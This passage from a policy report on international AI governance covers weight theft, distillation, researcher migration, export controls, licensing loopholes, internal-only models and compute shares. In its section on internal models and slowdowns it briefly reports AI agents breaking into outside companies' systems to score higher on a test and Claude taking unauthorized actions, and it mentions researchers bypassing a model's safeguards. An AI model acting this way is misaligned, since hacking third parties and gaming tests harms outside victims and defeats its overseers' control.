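| 5 | The same states when the theft is a top priority |

The upper levels matter most to a regime, because the outsiders with enough chips to make full use of a frontier model are mostly states with strong intelligence services, or companies that such states protect. The RAND researchers thought that no laboratory could yet reach level 5, and that getting there would take years of work and government help. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 to stop most criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but expressly did not aim to stop states that targeted the company with their most advanced methods.

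One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its model weights, so that a file this large takes a long time to steal. At a limit of one megabit a second, for example, 2 terabytes would take about 185 days to get out, which gives guards time to notice. The limit doesn't stop an employee who can copy the weights to a disk and carry it out of the building.

How a regime organises its members affects how likely theft is. A consortium that shares one advanced model among many laboratories has more sites to guard, and every member depends on the security of the least secure laboratory. A single guarded site has fewer weak points but is a more valuable target. If a treaty bars members from using a model but doesn't require them to delete it, the weights can still be stolen.

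### Distillation

An outsider can learn a good deal from a closed model without getting its weights. In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers questions or works through tasks, and developers train a weaker "student" on the results. These worked examples would have cost far more to produce by hand. In *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV, a former Alibaba engineer says distillation is attractive because a team pays for one expensive answer and can use it repeatedly.

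Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen model with 72 billion weights.

The compute for such a project is tiny. If each example ran to 5,000 tokens, which is only a guess, one pass through the data would take

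6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (10,750 × 5,000) = 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP,

or the equivalent of 16 hours on a single H100. This is less than a four-hundredth of the 10^22 FLOP at which the MIRI draft would require approval. A computing limit would miss it altogether.

But the student must already be a capable model, and building one takes an ordinary large training run. Distillation also can't reproduce all of the teacher's abilities. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who relied on it too heavily would come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

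On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The three US security agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies had used intermediaries that hid who the customer was, in breach of the American companies' terms of use. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, and said the $5.6 million DeepSeek had quoted as its training cost was misleading because it left out the value of the distilled data.

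China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations had no basis in evidence or law. It called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use and accused Washington of a double standard, saying American developers had distilled Chinese models too, according to The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). Distillation is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models.

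At least one part of the advisory is inconsistent. The agencies date DeepSeek's collection of data for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of teacher models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Later versions of V3 could have learned from those two models, but the original R1 could not have, because DeepSeek released it in January 2025. This possible error doesn't refute the general charge, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

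Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people who know the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The amount of distilled text is compatible with either view. Ten billion tokens would be about a 1,900th of the text on which the open research project Marin is training its model, but a page of expert reasoning can teach a model much more than an average page from the internet.

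A better test may be under way. American laboratories now hide more of their models' reasoning, and Anthropic described new defences against distillation in October. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* relays a report that DeepSeek is struggling with such obstacles, and estimates that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six. But the United States restricted chip rental at almost the same time, so a wider gap would not show whether the obstacles to distillation or the rental restrictions had caused it.

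The answer matters to a regime because a student model seldom becomes much more capable than its teacher. If the US official is right, a halt inside the regime would also slow the outsiders, who would soon have learned all they could from the existing models. If the other account is right, the outsiders would continue with their own methods and overtake the members within months.

Members have more control over distillation than over weights already published, because the laboratory runs the teacher and can refuse a customer. But it is hard to recognise which customers are distilling the model. A White House memo of April 2026 described campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, and promised to share information about them and help companies coordinate. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, was "underwhelmed" by these measures. The security agencies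 later advised laboratories to look for unusual patterns of use and to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, though altering answers could give honest customers worse ones. None of these defences protects an open-weight teacher, because outsiders can run it on their own machines and query it as often as they like.

### Researchers who move

Researchers carry knowledge that neither weights nor outputs contain, such as how to rescue a failing training run or which promising ideas a laboratory has already tried and abandoned. MIRI argues that few researchers can advance the most capable models, so even a handful moving to a state outside a treaty could help that state disproportionately. A treaty that banned dangerous research would also give them a reason to leave, because they could no longer work in their field at home.

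Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty would make it unlawful for member states, and for people and companies under their authority, to fund, host, supervise, teach, publish, equip or otherwise enable banned research anywhere in the world. A citizen of a member state who joined a laboratory doing such research in a non-member state would therefore break the law of their home country.

American export law already imposes a narrow duty of this type. According to Mondaq, BIS warned in May 2025 that Americans who know an AI model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence may need a licence to provide "any 'support'" for training it on behalf of companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. MIRI's version would drop the condition about military use and apply to the citizens of every member.

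States may generally punish their citizens for what they do abroad, but they can't easily arrest them there, and a non-member has no duty under the treaty to hand anyone over. The threat of punishment would therefore work best on people who want to come home, visit their families or keep property in a member state. It would be least effective on foreigners returning to their own country, and many researchers in leading laboratories are foreigners. If one of them went home to a non-member state, the former host country would have little legal authority over what that person did next.

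The draft's supporters would add milder measures. Governments would discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to hostile states, and would pay former AI developers to do safer work. The payments might be good value. Paying 10,000 researchers $500,000 a year would cost $5 billion a year, less than a tenth of the $53 billion that Alibaba alone had announced for AI. The payments would also raise how much an outsider would have to offer to recruit them.

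An outright ban on leaving would be much harder to defend. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's right to leave any country, with exceptions for purposes such as national security, and a government that used that exception against thousands of scientists would be stretching it. There is also little evidence on the size of the problem, and MIRI gives no figures for how many researchers have moved or would move. An expert could do far less in a country without chips than in a well-equipped laboratory, so the danger is greatest when a country outside the regime already has the chips.

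### Attempts to control weights

The United States briefly had a licence requirement for model weights under the AI Diffusion Rule. The requirement applied worldwide to closed models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more, and exempted weights that anyone could already download. BIS abandoned the rule before companies had to comply, so the requirement's effectiveness was never tested.

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 outright bans and 26 items that would need a licence. The restrictions on large models would cover the core technology, including weights and source code, of models that are trained on "important data" and have at least 2 trillion weights, or that rank among the world's top ten on measures such as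 performance and use. Chinese law defines important data broadly, as information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export.

The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises simplified procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports. It would therefore do little to restrict open releases, which supply most outsiders. A Chinese company that sold a closed model to one foreign buyer could face more scrutiny than one that published its weights for anyone to download. The commerce ministry justified the controls partly by the risk that "non-state actors" might use the technology to attack critical infrastructure, yet such actors are the most likely to rely on free downloads.

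Beijing may mainly want the option to act later. It ordered companies to register exports of all 40 technologies from the day it published the draft, the first time it has done so while a list was still open for comment. ChinaTalk expects the records to help officials decide what to license. Beijing could also stop granting automatic licences if it decided that China's best models were too valuable or too dangerous to give away.

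A developer can also make a model less dangerous before releasing it. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the general improvement between the two versions was several times larger than the effect of removing the data. Anyone with the weights can try to restore the missing knowledge, but this is probably harder than removing a refusal, since they must collect the material and train the model on it.

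### Whether restricting open weights backfires

Gomes argues that restrictions on open-weight models could make the world less safe unless governments offer an alternative to those models. Most countries cannot train large models. The United States has roughly three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%, and only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with AI chips. For everyone else, open weights are one of the few ways to have an AI system that a foreign company can't switch off. If governments restrict them, Gomes predicts, users will turn to informal copies, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation, where nobody can see what they do.

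Gomes adds that a ban on release would not address the real weakness, which is that further training can undo a model's safeguards. In a 2024 experiment, training on ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers adapt. Gomes argues that controls would work better on chips, which could record what they run and block large unauthorised jobs.

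The comparison with closed models leaves out what the developer can do afterwards. OpenAI could inspect the training examples, close the customer's account or withdraw the service, but a developer that has published its weights can do none of these. Gomes's evidence of displacement is also indirect. It includes chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools on the internet. This is evidence that people evade restrictions, but not that withholding the weights of a frontier model would leave more people with something equally dangerous. Controls built into chips would not cover the millions of chips already in use or those that an outsider makes for itself.

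Much of the disagreement disappears if the restriction applies only to the most capable models. People who want AI for schools, hospitals or local languages can often use smaller models, which run on ordinary servers and are already too widespread to recall. Gomes's argument is harder to answer when one country acts alone. If the United States had forbidden open release in December 2026, outsiders would still have had the best open-weight model, which was Chinese. If China had forbidden it instead, and nobody had kept a copy of its models, outsiders would have had to use Amazon's Ergo, which was less than three months behind by Raschka's measure. Only a joint restriction could have widened the gap further, and it would have worked only on models not yet released.

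American policy is moving the other way. The House committees recommend a national programme to build American open-weight models, which would provide public computing power and lawful access to the outputs of the leading closed models for training. Uren supports the idea because American companies will otherwise keep choosing Chinese models. The programme might well end their dependence on China, but it would also give every state outside a future regime a second free supplier, whose models would be trained partly on the outputs of the leading closed models.

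## Companies outside a licensing scheme

A licensing scheme can consider factors that a chip count does not measure, such as how a model behaves in tests and how well the company guards its weights. But a government can license only the companies it has some power over. That power may come from where the company has its headquarters, where it trains its models, where it releases them or where its paying customers are, and companies can avoid each of these in a different way.

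### One developer under four licences

Suppose a company has its headquarters and data centres in country A, sells its models in countries A and B, and wants to build a model that A's regulator would refuse to license.

If the licence applies to companies with their legal seat in country A, a company can create a parent company in country C and move its seat there. Its researchers, chips and customers can stay where they are, so the move costs little more than legal fees and perhaps some tax. Country A can make the move useless by basing the licence requirement on who owns the company or where its staff work.

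If the licence applies to training in A, a company can't avoid it by moving its seat, because its data centres are still in A. It has to train in C, where it needs chips, electricity and perhaps an export licence for the hardware. It can then send the weights to A over the internet in a few hours. A therefore needs a second rule against operating an unlicensed model, wherever it was trained.

If the licence applies to release, the company can train a model in A and let only its own staff use it. The company gives up direct sales, but its staff can still use the model to write software, do research and help build the next one.

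If the licence applies to sales in A, the company must satisfy A's regulator to sell there, wherever it is based. If it gives up A's customers instead, it can still train the model and sell it in B. People in A then can't buy the model, but someone in B could still use it in a cyberattack against them.

| The licence applies to | The company's way out | What this costs the company | What A could add |
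|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with their seat in A | Move the seat to C | Legal fees, perhaps tax | A test of ownership and where staff work |
| Training in A | Train in C | Finding chips and power there | A licence to operate the model |
| Release | Keep the model internal | Direct sales of the model | Duties that begin with training or internal use |
| Sales in A | Sell only in B | A's customers | An agreement with B |

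A government that uses several of these forms of leverage together makes its licensing scheme much harder to escape. The United States could do this because it has the headquarters of most leading developers, many of their data centres and a large share of their customers. Most other governments have leverage only through access to their markets.

### Foreign developers under the EU AI Act

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers places where no local company had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The EU is one of them, since France's Mistral AI trains general-purpose models but uses less compute than that. These governments have to regulate models from companies they "cannot license or tax".

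Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union's market, wherever the provider is based. A company that wants European customers therefore cannot avoid the Act by moving its headquarters or its training runs outside the Union. Most providers based elsewhere must also appoint a representative in the Union who keeps their documents and deals with the authorities.

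A developer can still avoid the Act, at least in part, by keeping a model internal. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble treats a model as being on the market if the developer builds it into a product sold in the Union, but makes an exception for models used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this exception covers a model that writes most of the code for a product sold in Europe.

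The remaining way to avoid the rules is to leave the EU market. The largest fine for the provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. Suppose a developer sells €40 billion of services a year, €8 billion of it in the EU, and half of its revenue is profit. The fine could reach €1.2 billion, while leaving would cost €4 billion in profit every year. The European Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model, so the company can't just pay the fine and keep ignoring the rules. It would leave only if complying cost more than €4 billion a year. Paperwork and testing cost far less than that, but a duty to hold back its best model for a year might cost that much. A developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing in Europe would lose much less by leaving.

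Researchers disagree about whether the Act changes models sold elsewhere, and Schwab and colleagues set out both sides. European data-protection law changed practice worldwide because companies had to rebuild their data systems, and running a second, weaker system made no economic sense. Sceptics reply that an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full documentation. Others point out that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and that signatories would find it too costly to make a different model for each market. The two views may be about different duties. A company can confine a written risk assessment to Europe, but if it has to train a dangerous skill out of a model, it will probably sell the altered model everywhere.

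Few other governments have tried anything similar. Only 22% of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues catalogued are in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. A small market that imposed a costly licence alone would mainly cause developers to withhold their products. Britain, for example, lacks both the American government's direct influence over the industry and the EU's market power, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025).

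### The American arrangement of 2026

The United States has no licensing law for the AI companies based there. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told the national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers could then ask whether an unreleased model counted as a "covered frontier model", as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. If it did, they could give the government access to it for up to 30 days before release.

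An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The White House cancelled the signing ceremony a few hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, and other technology leaders. According to Lawfare, the loudest public objection was that the review would slow American developers in the race with China. Some critics also feared that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing requirement. The order rules out mandatory licensing, and Just Security, a law and policy publication, argued that the president could not have imposed it without statutory authority.

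Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls instead. Its export agency, BIS, ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using two models, Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

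The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform forbidden cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after 19 days. In return, it had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, coordinate with the government on future models, and offer Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations.

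OpenAI had meanwhile come under pressure over GPT-5.6. According to RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, the company confirmed in late June that it would first release the model only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted, though it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". The restricted release lasted two weeks, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

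Without a licensing law, the government had stopped or delayed models from both leading American developers within a month of the executive order. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but kept it secret. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether developers may share their models with other governments.

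Export law gives the US government unusual power over developers. It can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so whether it applies can depend on who uses a model as well as where the model is. A company in California could not escape an order like the one in June by moving its headquarters to Singapore, because it would still have to export the model. Keeping the model internal would help only partly, because the June order covered Anthropic's foreign staff, whereas an ordinary release licence would not affect them.

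However, the arrangement is legally weaker than it looks. The Atlantic Council notes that export controls normally target a defined use, such as making a weapon, and that BIS did not name one. The Council wants Congress to pass a law that would also bind later administrations. De Mooy objects mainly to the secrecy, and points out that export rules on encryption and computer hardware have long used published thresholds while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

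The order also had no effect on developers abroad. RANE warned that such restrictions could give Chinese companies an advantage in developing and selling competing models. The delay was short, but foreign customers learned that the US government could cut off their access to an American model overnight. That gives them a reason to prefer models whose weights they can download and keep.

### Models that never leave the company

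A licence that applies at release does not cover a model that its developer never releases. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased model, which it called Model 2, for coding, AI agent tasks and generating data. It had no plans to release the model and told Axios that training such exploratory versions was a standard part of its research, according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

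*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said in November that both companies had models far more powerful than those on sale, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some people inside the companies wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, while others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, but neither company denied having such models. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

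Unreleased models have already done harm. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the company Modal Labs and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The agents ran on models that OpenAI had not yet released, so a rule requiring a licence to sell them would not have applied.

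Internal use can be valuable enough to make up for lost sales. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproved for more than 150 years. Mills reports that some people foresee the strongest models staying inside the companies, which would sell products based on them for science, mathematics and business. A licensing law would then have to specify whether selling a model's results counts as releasing the model. If such sales did not count, a company could earn money from an unlicensed model indefinitely.

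Some existing rules apply before release. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they don't need permission to continue. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also covers models in development. It calls for controls on dangerous capabilities, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it, and companies can decline to sign. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

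### Whether regulation drives developers away

AI companies and their political allies often say that strict rules will send development elsewhere. At a 2025 summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". OpenAI told the US government the same year that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Abiri (2025) collects such statements in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, along with a May 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act.

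Altman said within days that OpenAI had no plans to leave, and it still sells its models there. In the known cases of withdrawal, companies have mostly withheld a product temporarily rather than moved a laboratory. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in the spring of 2023, after the data-protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and restored it about four weeks later with new privacy notices and age checks. In 2024, Meta withheld its open-weight models that could process images from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, but kept its other business there.

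Companies sometimes move their headquarters. The start-up Manus, which builds AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025, though observers mostly attributed the move to its need for American investment and technology rather than to Chinese safety rules. When Meta agreed to buy Manus that December, China's commerce ministry opened a review of whether the deal complied with Chinese export-control law, so the company was still subject to Chinese oversight after the move.

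These cases are weak evidence of how companies would respond to stricter rules. Companies have so far had to write documents, run tests and accept short delays, none of which would justify leaving a rich market or moving thousands of staff. A ban on training the next model would threaten a developer's whole business, and far more companies might then consider moving. They would still need chips, which the United States could stop them from taking abroad.

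Abiri argues that weakening safety rules does not produce a lasting advantage. The performance gap between the leading American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a government that gives up safeguards for speed soon loses the lead it gained. Abiri adds that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. But AI's rapid spread also weakens the case for a licence in one country. If foreign developers are only months behind, they can soon supply whatever the licence keeps off the market.

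Economists have studied the same question for factories under pollution rules. Abiri cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who concluded that the effects on competitiveness are generally small. Some plants in energy-intensive industries lost trade or moved, but transport costs, skilled workers and closeness to customers usually mattered more than the rules. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde had earlier argued that well-designed rules can lead firms to innovations that more than cover the cost of complying. Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that rules encouraged cleaner technology, but that the benefits did not generally cover the regulated firms' costs.

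AI developers resemble these factories in some ways, since they need skilled researchers, who cluster in a few cities, and data centres that take years to build. But a finished model costs almost nothing to transport, so a developer that moves abroad can serve its old customers as soon as it has chips and staff. The pollution research also studied rules that made production somewhat more expensive, not rules that banned it.

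### Ships under foreign flags

For about a century, shipowners have been able to choose which country's law applies to their ships, much as a company might by moving its headquarters. A ship flies the flag of the country where it is registered and is subject to that country's law. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between ship and country but lets each country set its own conditions for registration. Many owners have therefore chosen "flags of convenience", registering their ships in countries that charge little and, at least in the past, carried out few inspections. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant tonnage, most of it for owners based elsewhere.

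Other governments responded by inspecting ships in their own ports. In 1982, the maritime authorities of fourteen European countries signed the Paris Memorandum, under which they share inspection results and inspect a ship more often if it or its flag state has a poor record. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it, and repeated detentions can lead to a ban from all the members' ports.

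Port inspection also extends treaties to ships from countries that have not joined them. Parties to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, must treat ships from non-parties no more favourably than their own. This does not break the rule that a treaty cannot bind a country that has not joined it, because the country where the ship is registered takes on no obligation. The shipowner accepts the port's conditions by sending the ship there.

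A large market can even change the rules worldwide. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, Congress passed a law in 1990 that phased single-hull tankers out of American waters, whatever their flag. Two years later, the UN's shipping agency adopted a similar rule for tankers everywhere. The larger open registries have also improved. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have spent years on the Paris Memorandum's white list of flags with good inspection records, although Panama slipped to the grey list in 2023. Owners can still register abroad for tax reasons or cheaper crews, but they have a commercial reason to avoid flags whose ships are often detained.

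A shipowner cannot avoid port inspections by changing a ship's flag. Under a comparable AI scheme, each large market would require a licence to sell there, and a developer could not avoid this requirement by moving its legal seat. The EU AI Act already works roughly this way.

Port inspections miss ships that don't need to enter the inspecting ports. Since 2022, hundreds of old tankers have carried Russian oil to buyers in Asia, often under obscure or false flags. They seldom call at Western ports, but they sail past European coasts and could spill oil there. A developer that sold only in countries that don't require a licence, or used its model only internally, would be in the same position. Inspection is also harder for AI. A surveyor can see a cracked hull, but a model may behave well in a test and badly afterwards, and testing it reveals little about how securely the company stores its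 weights.

### One company slowing down alone

A company can also hold back when no licence requires it to, but its rivals may then take its place. In late February 2026, the US Defense Department broke with Anthropic after a dispute over safety conditions and decided to phase out its use of Claude. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking skills, while OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small set of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). By September, according to an American developer, Zhipu's open-weight model had roughly caught up. Withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders a few months to repair their software but didn't keep its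 hacking skills from spreading.

Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads the field. It said a credible slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another (Quartz, 2026). Sceptics doubted both the plan and the company's motive. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa put the chance of a slowdown at zero in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The article also noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock listing only days before.

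OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down somewhat that summer. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in and later delayed its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyberattack capabilities. In mid-August, Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had temporarily paused some training and cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Fortune (2026) described the two companies as competing to look careful without slowing so much that customers would leave for a better model.

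In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a more capable group of agents behaving like those in the Hugging Face incident might do catastrophic damage. "Pacing" would not mean halting training, but taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it. The plan has three steps:

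1. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a company easier to check but does not require it to slow down. The limits on speed depend on what others do, as Gan's model of competing laboratories would predict.

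The example had some effect. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and the White House accord later that month included outside audits. Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would widen the gap between internal and public models. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

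By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed the commitment but found that the labs were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. In the essay under review, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asked for legislation to require evaluators and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still rejected a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

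Even companies that want to slow down together face a legal obstacle. One leading developer has said it would expect to slow or pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. But competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, which exists to stop firms from restricting supply together. An article in Lawfare argues that this uncertainty already discourages laboratories from cooperating on safety, and that policymakers could give such cooperation clearer legal protection. Without that protection, each company has a legal reason to decide alone, when it has the most to lose by slowing down.

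## What the excluded states could build together

Companies that escape a licensing scheme and states that stay out of a treaty still need somewhere to build their models. What the outsiders can build depends on who they are. A regime of the United States and its allies would leave out China. One between the United States and China would leave out Europe, Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf states. A regime founded by smaller powers would leave out the United States and China, which train nearly all frontier models.

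### What a frontier project needs

A frontier project needs chips (or factories that can make them), electricity, capital, researchers and data, and it goes faster if it can start from an existing model. Partners can send each other money and model weights within a day, but the electricity has to be where the chips are, and researchers may not want to move. Chips are the scarcest input because few companies can make good ones.

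The table compares the possible outsiders. "Middle powers" are states with money and technology but no developer at the frontier.

| | China | Middle powers, such as Japan, South Korea and the EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Makes its own, but too few and less advanced | Make most advanced chips, memory and lithography machines, but own few AI chips | Has most of the world's AI chips, but relies on Taiwan for new ones |
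| Electricity | Plentiful | Uneven, with very large sites planned in the Gulf | Growing, against local opposition to data centres |
| Capital | Large companies and state funds | Ample, but split among national budgets | By far the most |
| Researchers | Many, with experience of near-frontier models | Many, but few have trained a frontier model | Many, including many foreigners |
| Data | Its own, plus answers distilled from American models | Strong in industrial data | Plentiful |
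| Starting model | The best open-weight models | Other countries' open-weight models | The best closed models |

### Who has the compute and the money

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. The American share was 60% to 63% a year until 2024 and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch AI's figures.

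China's share looks larger if one counts the chips its companies use, including those they use remotely abroad, instead of the chips on its territory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts that total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip as the number of H100s with the same top speed. Stanford HAI (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million, so China would have about 16%, though the two counts may not refer to the same date.

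A good part of China's compute came through gaps in the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Institute for Progress forecast a much lower share, 7%, for the end of 2027.

American companies own many of the chips in the rest of the world. Five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever it was located. A host government could seize the chips on its soil, but there might soon be fewer of them. President Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would not let its companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

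Private investors put almost $286 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, a ratio of 23 to one. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that the Chinese figure excludes much state-directed money. Planned capital spending is probably a better guide to who will have chips. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, against $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, a ratio of only about 7.5 to one. Chinese start-ups are worse off than these four companies because they lack both compute and capital, as Chan told a House committee in written testimony.

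By 2031, the United States might still have nearly 70% of the world's AI compute, China about 15%, Europe 5% and all other countries 11%, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*.

### How far China is behind

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models range from a few months to more than a year. Epoch AI measured the gap on an index that combines many tests and found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. PolitiFact's *Is the U.S. 'leading China by a lot' in AI?* collected the views of officials and experts in January 2026. Trump told CBS's *60 Minutes* in November that China was "one year behind us", according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026).

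| Source of the estimate | Date | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | 7 (between 4 and 14) |
| David Sacks, then White House adviser on AI | June 2025 | 3 to 6 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | January 2026 | 6 |
| Matt Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment | January 2026 | 6 to 18 |
| Institute for Progress | 2026 | 6.5 |
| Donald Trump | November 2026 | 12 |

The gap may have narrowed recently, since the best open-weight models are Chinese and Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of only four months in 2026. But none of these estimates includes unreleased American models, which would be the real frontier if a regime froze development.

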